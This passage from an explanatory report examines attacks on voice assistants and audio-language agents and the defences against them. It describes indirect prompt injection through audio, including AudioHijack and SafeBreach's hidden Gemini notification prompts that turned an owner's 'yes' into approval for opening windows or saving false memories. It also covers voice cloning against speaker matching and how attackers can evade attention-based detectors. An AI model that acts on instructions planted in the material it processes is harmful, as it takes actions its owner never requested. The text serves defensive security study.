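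An agent can also act long after the sound has stopped. Alexa+ can monitor a product's price and buy it when the price falls below a target, using the customer's default address and payment method. Amazon's example is a purchase at 3 a.m. while the customer is asleep. Users can also ask Alexa to remember facts, or create routines by voice that combine several actions, such as changing the lights and playing music. If Alexa mistook a remark for one of these requests, the error might survive a restart, unlike the attack that Esposito and colleagues ran through an Echo's own loudspeaker. This inference is based on Amazon's descriptions of the features and would still need testing. A mistaken shopping request would also lead to a purchase only if the price fell below the target.

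Alexa+ responds with a clarifying question when it doesn't understand a request. That should prevent some mistakes, but not those where the model confidently misinterprets what it hears, such as by treating a complaint about a stuffy room as a request to open the window.

### When a transcript becomes an instruction

If somebody in a meeting jokes, "Let's just send the client the whole file," a transcription service only writes down the joke. If the company then connects the transcripts to an agent that looks for tasks and can send email, the agent might send the file, even though the microphone and recogniser have not changed and every word of the transcript is correct. Similarly, a doctor's remark that a patient might stop a medicine next month could change a prescription if the software that receives the transcript is able to do so.

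A speech recognition system can treat a remark that people hear as a joke as a command. This lets an attacker use indirect prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in material that a model is supposed to treat only as information. Chen and colleagues argue that audio-language models are particularly vulnerable to this because sound can carry both the user's request and the material the request is about. If a user says "summarise this" and then plays a recording of someone speaking, the model receives both voices as audio and has to distinguish the user's request from any instructions in the recording.

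Chen and colleagues describe two ways that altered audio could reach a model besides recordings that the user supplies. A participant in an online meeting could send it from their own microphone to an assistant that is listening to everyone. Some agents also fetch audio automatically from web pages and messages. Chen and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers and can connect to WhatsApp and Slack. The owner of such an agent might never hear the recording, so the attacker wouldn't have to disguise it.

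By 2026, researchers had measured parts of this problem. Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of indirect prompt injection through sound, which demonstrated it on two models with changes that people could hear. Their AudioHijack attack succeeded against published models and commercial services, but they fed the recordings directly to the models. The results therefore apply more closely to uploaded files and online meetings than to sound played aloud in a room.

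Krčo and colleagues simulated a bank in which agents worked from transcripts. Even the most cautious agent stopped only about half of the false orders. But these were explicit payment orders, and an agent would probably act on a vague remark less often.

Neither experiment used ordinary conversation, so we can't tell from them how often an agent would mistake the joke about the client's file for an instruction. Laskar and colleagues' comparison comes closer because it tested whether models used tools at the right times, but the people in that test were always addressing the model. A direct test would give an agent many hours of real meetings that contain no requests to it and count the actions it takes.

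### Why the set may be shrinking

Voice systems may be getting better at rejecting the wrong sounds even as more people use them. In April 2026, Google announced better speech recognition for Gemini for Home and said that the assistant's conversation mode had become better at ignoring background chatter. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google added better filtering of accidental wake-ups in June. The same update made the assistant end a conversation sooner when the user says "Stop" or "No thanks", which shortens how long the microphone stays on. Amazon claims that the chip in its new Echo Dot detects conversation better and filters out noise.

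These improvements probably remove some exploitable sounds, such as the "currant" that Alexa transcribed as "current". But the companies announced them without giving error rates, and the problems continued afterwards. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes for follow-up* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google was still fixing faults in how Gemini for Home handled follow-up commands in November. Better recognition of ordinary speech is also weak evidence that a recogniser will resist recordings an attacker has altered to fool it.

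Context other than sound could help more. According to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*, some Echo Show displays let a user interrupt Alexa without the wake word only when the user is in view of the camera and facing the screen. A radio playing in an empty room couldn't use this feature, but it might if the owner were standing in front of the display.

Speaker recognition could exclude most strangers and broadcasts, but manufacturers don't always use it that way. Amazon presents Alexa's voice ID as a way to personalise the service, such as by choosing music for the person speaking. Google's conversation mode works for everyone in the house, including guests. Apple comes closer to restricting access by comparing a voice with the owner's recordings, although this check applies to the wake phrase on personal devices.

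The set of exploitable sounds shrinks most clearly when a platform closes. After Google closed its platform for third-party voice applications in 2023, attackers could no longer publish sound-alike applications there. Alexa+ may also make similar names less of a problem, because a user can ask for an oven repair without naming a company. The assistant then chooses the service, so a dishonest company would have a reason to influence that choice instead of imitating a rival's name.

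The whole set shrinks only if these gains outpace the growth in commands. If better recognition removed 80% of the exploitable sounds for each command, but an assistant had ten times as many commands, the set would still double in size. Replaying the 2020 recordings to current devices would show how much the wake-word problem has improved, though attacks on agents would need new tests. Even a smaller set could do more damage if the remaining sounds triggered worse actions. In the invented example of the assistant that gained the power to buy things, send messages and unlock doors, false activations would have to fall by about 97% to bring the expected harm back to that of playing unwanted music.

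## What defences can and cannot rule out

A defence can act on the sound that reaches a voice system or on the recogniser, check who is speaking, or control what the system does next. Bispham reviewed eleven kinds of defence in 2020 and rated only two as strong. An owner who stays near the device can hear plain spoken commands and stop them, and a better microphone can block inaudible ones. Neither helps when the recogniser mistakes an audible remark or a nonsense word for a command, and she rated every defence against that problem as weak.

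### Detecting loudspeakers and distorted speech

Most of the attacks described so far are played through a loudspeaker, so a device that responded only to live voices would block many of them, whatever words they contained. Bispham describes several ways to distinguish a live voice from a loudspeaker. One detects frequencies that human voices don't produce, another detects a loudspeaker's magnetic field, and a third detects the effect of a moving mouth on wireless signals in the room. The first two miss some kinds of loudspeaker, and the third works only at home. A fourth method compares how a sound's power is spread across frequencies. It detected 90.2% of synthetic voices in a limited set of recordings, but an attacker could test recordings beforehand and use only those that pass.

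Playback detection doesn't stop someone who shouts through a letterbox. It also can't protect an audio-language model from a file the user has asked it to process, because the file is supposed to be a recording. And it would lock out people with disabilities who speak through a speech synthesiser. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) notes that voice assistants did not use playback detection at the time.

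Blocking a known broadcast, as Google apparently did with the Burger King advertisement, hardly inconveniences owners because it rejects only one recording. But the manufacturer has to know about the recording first.

Carlini and colleagues tested two defences against their own distorted commands. The first was a filter that randomly discards some of a recording's audio samples. The distorted commands were already barely intelligible to a recogniser, so the filter should harm them more than it harms normal speech. The researchers tested it with Google's recogniser on about 16,000 normal and 28,000 distorted recordings.

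| Share of the recording kept | Distorted commands transcribed correctly | Loss of accuracy on normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.74% | None |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06% |
| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35% |

The researchers preferred the 92% setting because the stricter one would annoy users who depend on voice control. But at 92%, an attacker would need only about 1.6 times as many attempts for the same number of successes.

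The second defence was a classifier trained to distinguish distorted commands from normal speech. It caught 99.8% of the distorted commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the normal ones. If one command in 10,000 were an attack, the classifier would reject about 20 normal commands for every attack it caught. Even so, someone who gives ten commands a day would have only one wrongly rejected every 50 days on average.

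The classifier did worse on sounds unlike its training data. It caught 69.3% of the white-box commands, which the researchers had made by a different method. It also wrongly rejected 0.8% of 569 recordings of people with various accents. At that rate, the same owner would have about one request rejected every 12 days. The test did not cover speech impairments. Nonsense commands such as Bispham's, spoken in a clear synthetic voice, would probably get past this classifier more easily because they lack the distortion it learned to detect.

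### Checking the recogniser's answer

A manufacturer can also train the recogniser to reject known near-matches. This worked well for the wake-word detectors in the FakeWake study, but Bispham cites research in which language systems became less accurate on ordinary input after training to resist word substitutions. She also doubts that such training would help much against sentences like "your card is an ace", because they are hard to generate automatically in large numbers.

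A second check on the wake word can catch mistakes that the first detector makes. The chance that a sound passes both is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts | first accepts)

In the 2020 study of smart speakers, the last factor was about one half overall but only 4% for Cortana. If two checks learned from similar data, they may make similar mistakes, which would make the last factor high. A second check is most useful when it works differently from the first.

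Bispham therefore tried FlexSR, a recogniser that other researchers had based on a theory of how people recognise words. It describes each sound by 18 features of how the vocal tract produces it. It has no language model, so mishearing one word doesn't make it more likely to mishear the next. In her design, the assistant's usual recogniser would transcribe a command and FlexSR would then check whether the sound was a plausible pronunciation of it. If not, the assistant would refuse the command and warn the owner aloud.

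She tested the idea with a version of FlexSR that teaches pronunciation to language learners. First, she gave it five distorted commands from Carlini and colleagues and the same commands in a live human voice.

| Command | Pronunciation errors found, live voice | Pronunciation errors found, distorted |
|---|---|---|
| What is my current location | 2 | 5 |
| Tweet goodbye | 1 | 4 |
| OK Google | 1 | 1 |
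| Turn on airplane mode | 0 | Rejected outright |
| Call 911 | 0 | 6 |

FlexSR reported errors in every distorted command, but also in three of the five genuine ones. A rule that tolerated up to three errors would have accepted all the genuine commands and blocked every distorted one except "OK Google". But a rule chosen to fit these ten recordings might not work on others.

Bispham then tested 14 real words, spoken by a native speaker, and 42 nonsense words that rhymed with them. FlexSR accepted only 6 of the nonsense words but rejected 7 of the real ones. If each word passed independently at these rates, a three-word nonsense command would be accepted about 0.3% of the time and a genuine one only 12.5% of the time. An extra-phoneme error appeared in 7 nonsense words and no real ones. Rejecting only words with this error would have allowed every real word, but also 35 of the 42 nonsense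 words.

Bispham suggests that a version designed for security could reject fewer genuine words. A synthetic voice spoke the nonsense words, so FlexSR may have reacted partly to the voice. She picked the words at random, not because they fooled Google Assistant, so the test doesn't show whether FlexSR would catch the ones that do. A system designed to find faults in learners' pronunciation would probably also reject more speech from people with strong accents or speech impairments.

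A second recogniser can't help when the transcript is correct but the assistant misunderstands the meaning. For these attacks, Bispham proposes comparing the intent a system finds in a sentence with the intent it finds in a translation of that sentence. She explored this with Google Translate. French, for example, uses "solde" for a bank balance and "équilibre" for physical balance, so translating the question about a "current balance protection relay" could reveal that it isn't about money. This would fail if the translator made the same mistake as the assistant, and a bad translation could also block a genuine request.

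### Defences for audio-language models

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against their AudioHijack attack. One added a warning to the model's instructions, with examples of normal and hijacked requests. On Voxtral-Mini, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most of the attacker's aims. Press accounts that say defences cut the attack's success by only about 7% probably refer to this result. But the result covers only one defence and excludes two aims for which the warning apparently helped more: making the model refuse a request and making it pass on a phishing link.

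The other defences try to detect an attack. The model can compare its answer with the user's request. Software can hide part of the audio and measure how much the model's predictions change, because small disturbances can stop an altered recording from working as an attack. It can also examine how much weight, or attention, the model gives to the recording and how much to the user's request, because AudioHijack works partly by shifting attention towards the recording.

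| Detection method | Attacks caught | Normal cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks its own answer | 28% | 4% |
| Hiding part of the audio | 64% to 79% | 21% to 36% |
| Examining attention | 93% | About 2% |
| Examining attention, when the attacker expects it | 69% | About 8% |

The last two false-alarm rates are estimates, because the researchers instead reported the share of flagged cases that were attacks (98% and 90%). The estimates assume that the test contained equal numbers of attacks and normal cases.

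The self-check missed nearly all attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim not to hear the audio, since those answers can look innocent. An older method slightly distorts the whole recording and compares the results. It was little better than guessing, and would have picked out a recording altered by an attack from a normal one less than 60% of the time.

Examining the model's attention worked best as a defence, but an attacker who anticipated it could shift that attention less. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points and cut the share of attacks caught from 93% to 69%. The defence also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a customer who only sends audio to a company's service can't add it.

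### Matching the speaker's voice

Voice matching compares a command with recordings of authorised users. In principle it covers more attacks than any other defence, because it rejects a stranger's command whether the command is plain speech, nonsense or music. It can't stop errors that begin with an authorised user's speech, such as when the assistant misinterprets a remark or opens a skill whose name sounds like the one requested.

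Voices vary with age, health and surroundings, so a voice-matching system has to tolerate some difference. Bispham cites an estimate that voice matching lenient enough for users to accept was only 80% to 90% accurate in background noise. She also mentions a BBC journalist who got past a bank's voice check and into his brother's account in 2017.

Synthetic speech makes the problem worse. A study by He and colleagues tested whether an attacker could imitate an Alexa user without an advanced voice-cloning program. The researchers cut recordings of a person's ordinary speech into diphones, which run from the middle of one phoneme to the middle of the next, and joined them into new commands. The recordings didn't have to contain the words of the command, so an attacker could take them from a video or a phone call.

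Alexa gives voice applications a score for how well a speaker matches a user's profile. In these tests the score was 0, 100, 200 or 300. The researchers created 20 profiles and tried nine commands on each, including one to unlock a car. Alexa understood 169 of the 180 commands, and the imitation received the highest score for 19 of the 20 users. Half the commands worked with 30 seconds of the target's speech, and 80% did with four minutes. When the target's speech lacked a needed piece, the researchers took it from another speaker of the same sex.

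In 44 of 180 pairings of different people of the same sex, a natural-sounding synthetic version of one person's voice scored 200 or 300 on the other's profile, without any attempt at imitation. An application that accepted scores of 200 or higher would have accepted the wrong person in about a quarter of these pairings. One that required 300 would have made fewer such errors but rejected the real user more often.

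The experiment doesn't show how often the attack would work in a home. To avoid using people's biometric data, the researchers created the profiles with high-quality synthetic voices modelled on the recorded speakers. They also sent the sound to Alexa digitally instead of playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. The results come from 2024, before Alexa+. He and colleagues note that Amazon doesn't claim that its matching can authenticate a user. The results do show that a match between two voices isn't good evidence that the owner is speaking.

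Voice matching also causes problems for legitimate users. Carlini and colleagues point out that people may switch it off if it keeps rejecting them, and that it can't work on a public kiosk for visually impaired people, which has no earlier recordings of its users' voices. Someone whose speech changes from day to day because of an illness would probably be rejected more often than most.

### When a "yes" approves the wrong thing

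An assistant can alert the owner to each command with a beep, a light or a vibration. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker would have great difficulty cancelling out a beep with another sound, but they expected users to stop noticing the alerts over time. An alert may also come too late, for example if the assistant has already sent a message.

Asking for confirmation gives the owner time to object, but an attacker can record a "yes" in advance, as Esposito and colleagues did with the Echo. An answer that changed each time would be harder to predict. Carlini and colleagues considered audio CAPTCHAs, which ask people to transcribe speech that is meant to be hard for computers to recognise. In 2016 they tested 50 from each of two services, and Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of one set and more than half of the other. Better recognisers would presumably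 make such tests even less useful now. A CAPTCHA hard enough to stop these recognisers might also stop many people, especially those with hearing difficulties.

Even if the owner personally says "yes", the assistant may take it as the answer to a different question. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how an attacker could send an Android phone a message containing hidden instructions for Gemini. When the owner asked Gemini to read out notifications, the instructions made it add a question, such as whether to open a window. The owner either couldn't understand the question or didn't hear it because it appeared only on the screen. Gemini then asked something harmless aloud, and the owner's "yes" approved the hidden request.

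Google already had a defence against delayed commands of this kind. SafeBreach, a security company, inferred from its tests that the defence checked whether the owner's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last output. The owner's "yes" passed because that output included the hidden question. In demonstrations, the researchers opened windows, started a video call, saved a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task.

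Gemini transcribed the "yes" correctly, so a better recogniser wouldn't have helped. The reply was still exploitable because the owner meant "yes, that's all" and Gemini treated it as "yes, open the window". To prevent this, the assistant would have to record what the owner could have heard and accept answers only to that. Requiring the owner to name the action would also help, because a person who has to say "open the window" is less likely to approve it by accident than one who only has to say "yes".

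SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025. In November, Google confirmed that it had blocked the attacks by improving its content classifier, a program that screens text for malicious instructions. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the change on its servers and that researchers found no evidence of real attacks. However, SafeBreach argues that the deeper problem remains because the model still receives trusted instructions and outside material together.

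### Why testing can't list every bad phrase

Suppose a manufacturer plays n randomly chosen phrases to an assistant and none of them triggers a command by mistake. If the true share of dangerous phrases is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, of

p ≈ 3/n

After testing a million phrases without a failure, the manufacturer could say that probably no more than three phrases in a million are dangerous. This would be reassuring about accidents. But at that rate, up to 480 billion of the 160 quadrillion four-word sequences in a 20,000-word vocabulary could be dangerous.

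The calculation also assumes that the attacker picks phrases at random. A real attacker would start with rhymes, reused words or computed changes, which succeed much more often. The result also applies only to the voices, rooms and software in the test. Bispham's retest of Google Assistant shows that results can change a lot in six months.

Bispham explains that to perform well, a recogniser has to understand the requests users are likely to make, but to be secure, it also has to reject every sound that isn't a request. Those sounds are too numerous and varied for any training set to represent in enough detail.

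Mathematical proof isn't a practical substitute for testing. Bispham cites researchers who argue that such proofs suit closed systems whose inputs an engineer can define exactly. Nobody has exactly defined the sounds that people would hear as "unlock the door". Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to keep an advantage as long as people and machines process speech differently.

Testing is still useful for finding and removing the easiest attacks and for measuring how often accidents happen.

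### Limiting what an unverified voice may do

A designer who can't list the dangerous sounds can still list the actions that an assistant is able to take. Let A be the set of actions that a voice can trigger without further proof of who is speaking. If software outside the recogniser enforces this limit, any sound, however badly misheard, leads either to an action in A or to nothing. If c(a) is the cost of action a, then

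harm from one command ≤ the largest c(a) for any a in A

This formula doesn't include the recogniser's error rate, so the limit holds even if that rate is much worse than the manufacturer believes. In the earlier invented example, unlocked doors cost $2,000 per million false activations. Requiring separate proof before the door opens would remove most of that cost, even though the recogniser would make as many mistakes as before.

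The proof shouldn't depend on sound alone, because the attacker can also produce sound. A fingerprint or a button press on the owner's phone is better than a spoken PIN, which someone could overhear and replay. A spoken PIN is also weak against an attacker who reaches many devices. If everyone chose a four-digit PIN at random and each device allowed three guesses, an attacker who played three guesses to 10,000 devices would expect to get into three. Many people choose obvious numbers, so the real total would probably be higher.

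A locked screen can limit an assistant in the same way if the assistant can't get around it. A lock stopped most of Diao and colleagues' commands, but not phone calls. Bispham mentions researchers who bypassed a Windows computer's lock screen by giving voice commands to Microsoft's Cortana.

The same principle applies to agents that work from transcripts. An agent that summarises meetings doesn't need to be able to send email. If its summaries have to be emailed, it could prepare a draft and wait for someone to approve it on a screen that shows the recipient and the full text. That would also protect against a recogniser with a backdoor, and against a joke that is transcribed correctly but that the agent treats as an instruction, as long as the person reads the draft before approving it.

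These limits are least convenient for the people who need voice control most. Someone who can't use their hands may be unable to type a PIN or press a button on a phone, and requiring either at every step could make the assistant useless to them. A switch within reach might work for some users. Designers can also treat opposite actions differently, for example by letting any voice lock the door but not unlock it. The right choice depends on who lives in the home.

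A designer also has to consider what permitted actions can do together or later. Reading messages aloud can be unsafe if one of them contains a door code, and a saved fact or a scheduled task may cause harm months later. The formula limits the harm from one command only if c(a) includes these later effects. Many small actions can also add up, so an assistant might need a daily limit on purchases as well as a limit on each one.
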